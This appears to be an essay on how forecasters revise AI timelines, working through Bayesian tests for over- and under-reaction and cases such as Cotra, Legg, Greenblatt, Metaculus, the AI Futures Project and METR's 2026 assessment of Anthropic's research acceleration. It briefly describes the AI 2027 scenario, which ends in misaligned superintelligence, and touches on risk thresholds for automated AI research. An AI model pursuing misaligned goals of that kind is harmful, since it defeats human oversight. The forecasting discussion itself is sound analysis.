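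A receding median is also consistent with the rule, which applies to probabilities and the average date but not to the median. With a constant hazard of 6.7% a year, a forecaster can be 93% sure that next year's median will be a year later than this year's. The average date, about 15 years away, has a 93% chance of moving one year later and a 7% chance of moving about 14 years earlier because AI has arrived, so its expected change is zero.

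### Testing for over-reaction and under-reaction

The 1-in-x limit can be applied repeatedly to a forecast that swings back and forth. A reader of Carlsmith's essay calculated the odds that someone who revises strictly by Bayes' rule would go from 20% to 30% and back ten times. Each rise has a probability of at most 2/3 and each fall at most 7/8, so the probability of the whole series is less than 0.5%.

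Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, proved that over any series of revisions, a Bayesian's expected *movement* equals the expected fall in *uncertainty*. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the probability, so it is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. People who change their minds a lot should therefore, on average, end up correspondingly surer of the answer.

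When a forecast goes from p to q, the movement is (q − p)² and the fall in uncertainty is p(1 − p) − q(1 − q). The movement minus the fall simplifies to (2p − 1)(p − q). The forecaster already knows p, and by conservation of expected evidence the average of q is p, so this difference averages zero, for one revision or for the sum of many.

In the 2019 version of their paper, Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses. The chance of two heads starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the chance drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. If it lands heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, a total movement of 5/16. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the starting uncertainty.

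Suppose a forecast of AI by some fixed date goes 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 80%. Each change of 0.15 adds 0.0225 to the movement, for a total of 0.09, yet uncertainty starts and ends at 0.16. A perfect Bayesian could produce this path, even though it looks like a fault, if at each step either good news would raise the forecast by 15 points or decisive bad news would send it to zero.

| Path | Chance | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Difference |
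|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 0% | 43% | 0.04 | 0.16 | −0.12 |
| 20%, 35%, 0% | 17% | 0.145 | 0.16 | −0.015 |
| 20%, 35%, 50%, 0% | 9% | 0.295 | 0.16 | +0.135 |
| 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 0% | 6% | 0.49 | 0.16 | +0.33 |
| 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 80% | 25% | 0.09 | 0 | +0.09 |

The differences, weighted by their probabilities, add up to zero. The climb to 80% happens one time in four, so seeing it once proves little. The simplest version of the test rejects a single forecast that starts at 20% only if its movement is at least 3.2, which would take more than 140 changes of 15 points.

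The chance that a Bayesian's forecasts on twenty unrelated questions would all climb from 20% to 80% is less than one in a trillion. One person's forecasts of the Automated Coder, the SAR and TED-AI are related because they all respond to the same news, so three climbs together are closer to one observation than to three. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3 before applying their main statistical test. Reaching that total would take 34 paths like this one.

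Identifying the fault would also take a second test. Excess movement usually points to over-reaction, but a forecast that keeps rising by similar steps suggests that the forecaster is absorbing old news too slowly. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested for this by checking whether one revision helps to predict the next, which it should not. In 50 of his 51 tests on economic and energy forecasts, revisions tended to go in the same direction as earlier ones.

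The next table, based on an example from Augenblick and Rabin, shows how different habits break the rule. The prior is 20%, and the evidence has a 32% chance of being favourable. Whether favourable or not, the evidence is four times as likely under the hypothesis it supports as under the other.

| Habit | After favourable evidence | After unfavourable evidence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 50% | 6% | 20% |
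| Over-reaction (squares the likelihood ratio) | 80% | 2% | 27% |
| Under-reaction (takes its square root) | 33% | 11% | 18% |
| Neglect of the prior (takes the square root of the prior odds) | 67% | 11% | 29% |
| Confirmation bias (squares the prior odds) | 20% | 2% | 7% |

Over-reaction and neglect of the prior pull the average towards 50% and produce too much movement. Under-reaction and confirmation bias push it away from 50% and produce too little. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 people forecasting world events and found about 20% too much movement. However, the same person can make both errors. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Someone who follows AI news daily sees mostly weak evidence, so they have many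 chances to over-react.

When AI models forecast, their reasoning can entrench the belief they started with. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's starting belief predicted how it would revise that belief while reasoning. Across many models, high starting estimates tended to rise relative to low ones, and forecasts tended to be less accurate where this entrenchment was stronger. A model that reasons at length about when human-level AI will arrive may therefore become more confident without having gained any evidence.

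The movement test can't show that a single forecast has moved too little, because a Bayesian's forecast may change very slowly for years. Suppose someone gives AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2035 and spreads that probability evenly over the days until then. Each day without arrival lowers the forecast by a tiny amount. The squares of those daily changes add up to almost zero, even if the forecast eventually falls from 50% to zero.

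Forecasters also can't apply the test to a series of dates alone. Moving an average date by three years is a large revision if the forecaster's range is four years wide, but a trivial one if it is fifty. For average dates, the theorem relates the squared changes to the fall in variance, so the test requires the spread as well. The theorem doesn't hold for medians. Forecasters who want others to check their revisions should publish their probability of arrival by the same fixed date each time, using the same definition.

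### Common errors

It is easy to count correlated evidence twice when news travels fast. Suppose the prior is 20%, and a new benchmark result that is four times likelier on the fast path than on the slow one raises the forecast to 50%. The next day, a respected forecaster moves to earlier dates because of that result. The second update should compare how likely this reaction was on each path, given the benchmark result. If the chance was 95% on the fast path and 90% on the slow one, the forecast should rise only to 51%. Counting the reaction as independent evidence of the same strength as the benchmark result would raise it to 80%.

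*Updating my AI timelines* lists seeing "almost everyone else updating towards shorter timelines" among several reasons for an earlier date. Other people's revisions are evidence if those people know something the forecaster doesn't, but if they have read the same papers, the forecaster's estimate already reflects most of their evidence.

Updating only on news that points one way distorts an estimate even more over time. Suppose a certain kind of breakthrough occurs in 60% of months on the fast path and 40% on the slow one. After ten months, five with a breakthrough and five without, the evidence cancels out, and a 20% prior on the fast path should stay at 20%. Counting only the breakthroughs would raise it to 65%, and counting only the empty months would lower it to 3%. Carlsmith recalls overhearing someone in 2018 who would accept empirical arguments for worrying about AI but only theoretical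 ones for comfort, so empirical evidence could only make that person more worried.

The news may also be one-sided. If a company announces its successes but not its failures, the forecaster has to ask how likely the *announcement* was on each path. A company that runs enough experiments will have something to announce on either path.

A change in the definition of human-level AI can look like a response to evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI will be able to do every office job by 2030 and, after an eventful year, gives a 55% chance that it will be able to do most office jobs by then. If they would have given the easier event 50% at the start, they have revised their estimate by only 5 points because of the year's evidence, and the other 20 points come from the new wording. A forecaster can also make the definition stricter. Carlsmith mentions the attitude that "it's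 not real AI if you can actually do it", which lets a forecaster postpone arrival indefinitely. Vague thresholds make both changes hard to notice. A forecaster can adopt a better definition, provided they keep reporting the old forecast beside the new one for a while.

People can also use the rules as an excuse to cling to an old estimate. Suppose someone once gave human-level AI a 1% chance of arriving by 2030 and now thinks 30% is right. They may notice that the 1-in-x limit allowed at most a 3% chance of such a rise, and settle for 5% to look consistent. That is sensible only if the 1% came from careful thought they have since forgotten. If it was a careless guess, Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and moving all the way to 30%.

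## Telling a justified revision from an unjustified one

When a forecaster moves from 1% to 30%, whether others should follow depends on the reason for the move, which may be new evidence, a corrected argument, a changed definition or other people's opinions. New evidence should move everyone who hasn't already taken it into account. If the forecaster corrected an argument, the old estimate was wrong from the start, and people who never relied on the faulty argument have nothing to revise. A changed definition gives others no reason to follow, and a move based on other people's opinions usually gives them little.

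### Cotra's move from 2050 to 2040

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors put the median for transformative AI at about 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she moved it to about 2040 and gave her reasons in unusual detail.

| Chance of transformative AI | Date in her 2020 forecast | Date in her 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
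| 50% | 2050 | 2040 |
| 60% | 2064 | 2050 |

She raised her probability of arrival by 2036 from 15% to 35%, a likelihood ratio of about 3 by her calculation. She attributed this ratio both to two years of further thinking and to things she had observed. The next table lists her reasons for an earlier date, roughly in her order of importance, and then two reasons for a later one.

| Reason | Kind | Could she have seen it in 2020? |
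|---|---|---|
| AI that automates most machine-learning research would be transformative, even if it couldn't yet do other science | Changed definition, backed by an argument | Yes |
| Such AI would not have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, so training it could be cheaper | Corrected argument | Yes |
| A language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain might be enough | Corrected argument | Yes, and she had thought of it |
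| Profitable AI would attract more research spending, and AI would speed up research | Corrected argument | Yes, her report mentioned it as an open question |
| Deep learning kept improving with scale | New evidence | No, but she had expected it |
| Some benchmark scores rose faster than forecasters had predicted | New evidence | No |
| A dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed | Corrected fact | Yes |
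| *Later:* larger models need more training data than she had assumed | New evidence | No |
| *Later:* companies had been slow to turn language models into useful products | New evidence | No |

Her four most important reasons were all available in 2020. So was the hardware correction, which by itself amounted to about two and a half years at the growth rates in her original model. Most of the ten-year move therefore came from better thinking about facts that had not changed. The revision can still be justified, since a forecaster who finds a mistake should correct it. But someone who already accepted these arguments in 2020 had little reason to revise their forecast in 2022, except for the benchmark results.

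The new definition complicates the comparison. In 2020 Cotra meant AI that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought AI that could automate most machine-learning research was enough. She argued that if such AI made the field ten times faster, the last ten years of work towards an AI scientist would take one year. If she is right, the date for the original event also becomes earlier, though by less than the first table suggests. One reader objected that AI research is limited more by computing power than by labour, so automating the labour would speed it up much less. Erdil and Kokotajlo were still arguing about this four years later.

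The 2022 Chinchilla study shows how one finding can be used to argue for both a later and an earlier date. Cotra's report had assumed that a model with N adjustable parameters needs training data in proportion to N^0.8, but the study found that the most efficient amount grows in proportion to N. Cotra had fixed the size of the model by comparison with the brain, so more data meant more computation and a later date. A reader replied that developers could still train models the old way, so discovering a more efficient method could only help them. The reader's argument is stronger. The later date follows from Cotra's assumptions, but only someone who places great trust in the brain-based model size should conclude that a more efficient way of training AI delays it.

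The most important correction to Cotra's forecast is missing from her own list. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) found that her forecasts of spending and hardware prices had held up well, but that algorithms had improved by about 200% a year, not 30%. Cotra had written in 2020 that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. She also knew of a study that found the computation needed for a fixed image-recognition score halving every 16 months. She chose a slower rate because researchers can aim directly at a benchmark but not at transformative AI. That was a sensible reason for some discount, but she had no basis for deciding how large it should be. The inputs a forecaster admits to having guessed are worth checking first, because a later correction is likely to come from there.

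The new curve also had an odd shape, with 10% on the roughly four years to 2026, only 5% on the next four, and 20% on the six after that. When a reader pointed this out, Cotra agreed that the 2026 figure looked a bit too high.

She acknowledged social pressure in both directions. A large revision makes one's earlier self look unreasonable, which is a reason to revise too little. But most of her friends expected AI soon, and for two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late. She had almost never heard that they were too early, which is what most economists and machine-learning researchers would have told her. Several of her reasons came from these friends, but they were arguments she could check herself, which is much better than adopting her friends' dates.

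### Cotra's forecasts of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 Cotra told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that she expected AI to become better than the best humans at any remote computer task in the early 2030s. This milestone is harder to reach than the one she had dated to 2040, so her view had changed by more than the gap between the two dates. Much of the change was probably a response to news, since ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the first reasoning models came out between the two forecasts.

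In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that there was a 10% chance a leading company's AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, meaning that the company could fire its whole technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. Other forecasters, including some who generally expected AI sooner than she did, told her that 10% seemed high. By March it felt about right to her again, because Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. She was right to give these results more weight than the other forecasters' opinions, because the results were evidence of what AI could do.

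Cotra may have overdone another revision that March. She decided that her January forecast of a 24-hour time horizon was much too low, and guessed that the true figure would be over 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's November figure of about a work-week falls between the two, although METR had changed its tasks by then and Cotra was guessing at the true horizon, whether or not anyone could measure it. The measurement that prompted her revision was so imprecise that she should have moved her forecast only part of the way.

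Later in 2026, in another Planned Obsolescence essay, she warned that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can double or triple the median. She separated three stages in the automation of AI research:

- **Adequacy:** AI can make some progress with no humans at all. She expected this within a couple of years and would not have been shocked to learn that it had already happened.
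- **Parity:** losing the AI would slow research more than losing the humans. She put this another couple of years later.
- **Supremacy:** research would go faster without the humans. She thought this would take up to one more year.

A person could therefore truthfully answer "two years", "four years" or "five years" on the same day without changing their beliefs. A listener who heard them switch from one answer to another in an interview would learn nothing about AI from the switch.

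In November 2026 Cotra called METR's report on Anthropic the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. She had seen only the redacted version, so she was relying partly on METR's opinion.

### Hinton and Bengio in 2023

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, both revised their forecasts in 2023. Hinton had thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years or more away. In May he changed this to 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence".

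Part of Hinton's reason was new evidence. Chatbots had begun to do things he had expected to take much longer, such as explaining why a joke is funny. He also corrected an argument. He had assumed that AI would improve as it became more like the brain, but came to think that digital systems might already have the better way of learning. Thousands of copies of one model can each learn different things and share everything they learn, which people can't do. That had been true of digital networks for decades, so he could have given it more weight long before 2023.

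Counted from 2023, his old range began in 2053 and his new one ended in 2043. The two ranges don't overlap, which suggests that the old one should have started much earlier.

Like Hinton, Bengio had expected to wait decades or longer and then revised his estimate to 5 to 20 years, but he expressed high confidence in that range. Even 90% confidence leaves only a 10% chance that human-level AI arrives before 2028 or after 2043. Such confidence is hard to defend when his own estimate had just moved by decades, and Hinton's open doubt was more appropriate.

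The two revisions showed that someone with deep knowledge of the field could expect human-level AI soon, but they were weaker evidence than many people thought. Both men were reacting mainly to systems that anyone could use and to arguments they had explained in public, so someone who had already taken these into account could learn little from the dates. The two matching ranges were also not independent confirmations.

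### Legg's fixed date

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has barely changed his date for human-level AI since before the company existed. In 2009 he published a probability curve that peaked in the mid-2020s and had an average of about 2028, according to AIgazine's *AGI probability forecast from 2009 points to 2028 timeline*. In 2011 he gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. About two years before 2028, he again gave a 50% chance by that year, this time for "minimal AGI", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

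Legg was justified in keeping his date only if new evidence offset the years that had passed without arrival. A smooth curve through his three points from 2011 puts nearly 39% of the probability before the end of 2025. Once those years had gone by without human-level AI, the chance of arrival by 2028 should have fallen from 50% to about 19%, and the median should have moved to about 2035. To justify returning to 50%, Legg needed evidence more than four times as likely if human-level AI was going to arrive by 2028 as if it wasn't. The progress of the 2020s could well have supplied that evidence.

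Another possible explanation is the definition of AGI. Legg's minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories, three to six years later. If his 2011 forecast was closer to full AGI, then his date for it has moved from 2028 to somewhere between 2031 and 2034. That shift is nearly as large as the passage of time alone would have produced, so the progress of the 2020s would have hardly changed his mind.

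Keeping the same date is therefore weak evidence of good judgment until the date arrives. In Legg's favour, he chose 2028 when very few researchers expected human-level AI so soon, and he chose it because he thought computing power and data would keep growing exponentially, which they did. In November 2026 he raised his probability of minimal AGI before 2028 by 15 points, to a provisional 65%. Almost another year had passed without it, which by itself would lower the probability, so the new evidence must have influenced him more than that rise suggests.

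### Greenblatt's move to a later date, and back

Ryan Greenblatt's revision of August 2025 went the other way. He had thought AI progress might be very fast that year, in which case he expected an AI to have a 50% time horizon of eight hours by about August. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. The time horizon's doubling time had fallen from 185 days in 2024 to 135 in 2025, a much smaller speed-up than in his fast scenario, and Greenblatt thought that even this might be a single jump that came with OpenAI's o3 model.

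| Full automation of AI research | Start of 2025 | August 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the start of 2029 | 25% | 15% | just under 30% |
| By the start of 2033 | 50% | 45% | – |

The passage of time accounts for little of the first drop. If the monthly chance of automation had been constant, eight months without it would have lowered 25% only to about 22%. The rest of the drop came from the failed prediction and from working through the steps that remained. Greenblatt thought full automation by 2029 would probably require AI to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. The length of tasks AI can do would have to double every 96 days, and he gave that about a 25% chance. Even then, he expected AI to need more than another year to do all the engineering, and longer to do the rest of the research.

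The later date changed less because the same news that counted against an imminent leap also made him more confident that the steady trend would continue.

A reader asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into one product, GPT-5, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible. That is a fair concern about GPT-5, but he was also relying on eight months of releases and on several very large training runs, none of which had produced a big jump.

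He reversed himself in early 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. Several new models in a row had beaten his expectations. He had also tested AI on two software projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years of work, and it completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of that work. He had expected AI's horizon on easy-to-check software tasks to be about 4 times its horizon on METR's tasks, but now put it at around 20 times. He also listed evidence against his new view, chiefly that AI's judgment was poor in many fields and improving more slowly than its other skills.

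The August revision was justified, although it moved him away from what now looks like the truth. He had expected horizons to double every 170 days, which would have brought them to about 15 hours by November 2026, but METR measured about a work-week on its new tasks. When he made the revision, though, the fast progress he had described beforehand hadn't happened, and he lowered the forecast by a moderate amount. A forecaster who never moved to a later date after such a failure would be counting only the evidence for an earlier one.

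### The Metaculus crowd

In August 2020 Matthew Barnett posted a question on the forecasting website Metaculus asking when somebody would first build, test and publicly announce a general AI system. The system has to meet four conditions, one of which involves robotics. The crowd's median forecast was then about 50 years away, and by early 2025 it was about five years away.

| Date of the forecast | Median date | Distance |
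|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2070 | 50 years |
| Early 2025 | April 2030 | 5 years |
| October 2025 | October 2033 | 8 years |
| February 2026 | 2033 | 7 years |
| Mid-2026 | November 2030 | 4 years |
| Late 2026 | 15 April 2030 | a little over 3 years |

The latest estimate on Metaculus comes from about 1,900 forecasters. The question has kept the same four conditions throughout, so a new definition can't explain the fall.

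A change in who forecasts explains part of Metaculus's shift to earlier dates. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that the people who answer seem unusually interested in AI. A group of 33 superforecasters using the same definition in 2022 gave only a 25% chance of AGI by the late 2040s, so the choice of forecasters can shift the date by decades. Metaculus also gives recent forecasts more weight, which favours users who come back after each piece of AI news. But forecasts from fixed groups moved as well. Samotsvety, a team of successful superforecasters who follow AI closely, gave much earlier dates in 2023 than in 2022, and Cotra, an individual forecaster, also moved to earlier dates.

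Under-reaction is harder to establish. If the 2020 crowd gave a 10% chance of arrival by 2030, perfect Bayesians would have had up to a 1 in 5 chance of later raising it to 50%, so one such rise doesn't prove that the crowd made a mistake. The many shifts toward earlier dates weren't all separate surprises either, because most of the news concerned the same question, whether larger models trained on more data would keep getting more capable. A crowd that reasoned well should have learned much of the answer from the first few results and moved its forecast in a few large steps. The long, gradual shift after 2020 suggests that the crowd updated too slowly.

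That pattern had ended by 2023. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the crowd's 2023 median for "weakly general" AI, an easier event covered by a separate question, was January 2026. No such AI had arrived by then, and by mid-2026 the Metaculus median was September 2027. If the crowd had still been reacting too slowly in 2023, the median should have kept getting earlier.

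The most likely explanation is that the evidence did point mostly one way from 2020 to 2023, and that the crowd was slow to update on it while people who were readier to believe it joined.

The Metaculus median moved three and a half years later during 2025 and came all the way back in 2026. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes the same change of mood among experts, from scepticism in 2025 to sudden predictions of an intelligence explosion in early 2026, while AI kept getting steadily more useful. Some of the move to later dates came only from time passing without human-level AI, since the early-2025 forecast had put a quarter of its probability before mid-October 2026. By now, the passage of time alone would have moved that forecast's median to about the end of 2033. The return to April 2030 is therefore a real revision, to a date more than three years earlier,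 even though the median is almost the same as it was in early 2025.

Some of this revision may rest on other people's forecasts. Metaculus users list the AI Futures Project's November 2026 update among the question's key factors. A reader who moves their forecast earlier because of that update, and then again because the Metaculus forecast moved, counts much of the same evidence twice.

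## A revision worked through: the AI Futures Project, 2025 to 2026

The AI Futures Project, which made that November update, has published its reasons each time it changed its dates, so outsiders can see which inputs changed and judge whether each change was sound. It moved the dates later in December 2025 and earlier three times in 2026.

| Published | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
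|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | A new model, in which AI speeds up research less before it automates coding |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Time horizons were growing faster than the group had assumed |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on coding speed-ups and revenue |

In November 2026 the group forecast when more advanced AI would arrive. They all wrote that the SAR would likely arrive in 2027 and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

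### From a scenario to a model

*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025, is a story that runs from the first useful AI agents to misaligned superintelligence by the end of 2027. The title year was the most likely one, but Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's 2031, so both thought events would probably take longer than in the story.

A scenario written one step at a time tends to end too early, even if every step is the most likely one. Suppose a scenario has five stages, each of which most likely takes four months but takes six on average, because delays can be long. Choosing the most likely length for every stage gives 20 months. If the stage lengths are independent and follow gamma distributions, the most likely total is 28 months, and the chance of finishing within 20 is only about 8%.

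The group's first forecasting model put the arrival of the "superhuman coder", an AI slightly more capable than the Automated Coder, in December 2028. Lifland set his own median at 2030 because he suspected the model contained mistakes nobody had found. In August 2026 he still thought 2030 looked more accurate.

The AI Futures Model replaced the first model in December 2025. It tracks effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI does more of the coding and gets better at choosing experiments, a skill the group calls research taste. Both speed up the search for better algorithms, which raises effective compute further. The model originally used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. The new dates were later mainly because this feedback was weaker in its early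 stages, though the delay was smaller than newspapers reported.

### Two moves earlier, in April and August 2026

By April the AI Futures Project had new measurements from METR, including results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

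The doubling time mattered more than the threshold. With a starting point of 1.5 hours and constant doubling, the faster pace brings Kokotajlo's date forward by about 18 months and the lower threshold by another six. The change in pace also had better support, because it came from measurements that anyone could check. Being impressed by a model is a weaker reason to lower the threshold. The model's abilities had already raised the measured horizon, so lowering the threshold as well risks counting the same evidence twice.

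The group gave some weight to sales and to opinions inside the AI companies. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. Some company researchers whom the group respects expected automated AI research sooner than the group did. The group treated their opinions as modest evidence, reasoning that it would have had good reason to doubt an Automated Coder by 2029 if nobody at the companies had expected one.

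In August the group described its dates as only slightly earlier, although Kokotajlo's median had moved by about seven months. The larger change was in method. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does, so the AI Futures Project gave most weight to a new method based on how much AI speeds up coding. It also added a method based on the leading AI company's revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks. The group guessed how much a company would be earning when it reached the Automated Coder and estimated the date from that.

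Revenue is an indirect measure of ability because it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives another reason for caution. Growth in the leading companies' combined revenue sped up simply because Anthropic's share of the total was rising. Combined revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8 times in 2026, while OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. The group allowed for a slowdown by using a growth rate of five to seven times a year, although Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year for several years.

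Lifland and Halstead then used their own judgment to adjust the model's forecasts. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. He also listed a reason for an earlier date. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research suggested that Claude Opus 5 already matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers, and the forecasting model did not use research taste to date the Automated Coder.

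Moving his forecast later to allow for unknown mistakes made it more accurate in 2025, when the first model Lifland used turned out to be too fast. A model can easily omit a step that takes time, which is a reason to make this adjustment routinely. But a model can also omit something that saves time, and in November the evidence suggested that this one had. A forecaster who distrusts a model should usually widen the range in both directions, and should move the median only for a specific reason.

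### What METR found at Anthropic

METR investigated Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models free of charge, mostly to analyse data.

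Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR did see the models' scores and the dates when most employees could first use them. Those dates matter because a model can help build its successor long before the public hears of it, if it ever does.

The main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. The index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR estimated that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

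The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa notes that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Compared with the interval, the upper end hardly changes, but the lower end falls from a clear acceleration to almost none.

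METR's overall judgment also drew on evidence the public can't see. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the rate was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Anthropic's employees disagreed about the causes. One thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI's help they now tried far more. In informal polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made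 them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, which was sensible because an experiment that takes minutes to set up may still have to wait for a long training run.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration within the next year.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR said the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures of the models, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said many of the conclusions matched his own.

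Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR. In its favour, it openly criticised the redactions, although it acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future as a result. It also disclosed that a team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not confirming a view it already held.

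Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a true figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

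Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy. The threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra's reading is reasonable but not certain, because METR compared the present with a 19-month average that may include a slow stretch. In a separate document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

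### From METR's estimate to a date

The group first had to separate AI's contribution from other causes of faster progress. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the change, one way to calculate AI's share of the speed-up is 2^0.8, or 1.74. Lifland and colleagues arrived at 1.7.

They stress that employees would have to become much more than 1.7 times as productive to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Part of AI progress comes from larger training runs, and faster researchers do little to make those runs larger. If that part were half of the total, algorithms would have to improve 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Employees' productivity would have to rise even more, because they share limited computing power for experiments.

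The group then returned to the AI Futures Model, which simulates many histories of AI from randomly drawn inputs. The forecast normally uses all of these histories, but in November 2026 the group kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times that month. In those histories, the median arrival date for the SAR was February 2027, three months away.

Filtering is a crude use of Bayes' rule, in which a history that matches the observation keeps its full weight and every other history gets none. It can also show what else would have to be true. In the median matching history, AI had the research taste of a typical human researcher by September 2026. Keeping only the histories that also had a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026 gave later dates, because the acceleration since May had been slower than in most histories that matched November alone.

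They compared the filtered model with several simpler methods:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered on a 1.7-times speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
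| Employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

A simple model by Tom Davidson also gave a date in 2027, assuming that software improvements alone can cause an explosion in AI abilities.

The methods are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The research-taste method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, and most of the others use data from Anthropic, so an error in that data could affect several dates at once. Employees may exaggerate how much AI helps them, which would make the date based on their reports too early. But that method and the ones based on research taste and automation levels leave out any further speed-up as AI automates more of the research, which would make their dates too late.

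All but one of the rows put the SAR in 2027, so any author could conclude that it would probably arrive that year without relying on the February date. The forecast for TED-AI also depends on how soon it would follow the SAR. An author who gave the SAR a 70% chance of arriving in 2027 and TED-AI a 50% chance would be assuming that, if the SAR arrived that year, TED-AI had about a 7 in 10 chance of following before the year ended. In August, Halstead had thought it 25% likely that unmodelled steps would make the gap between the Automated Coder and TED-AI at least six months.

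### What a 4% surprise means

Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, a speed-up of 1.7 times by November had less than a 4% chance. Filtering assumes that this unlikely history really happened, but the model may instead be wrong, or METR's estimate may be too high.

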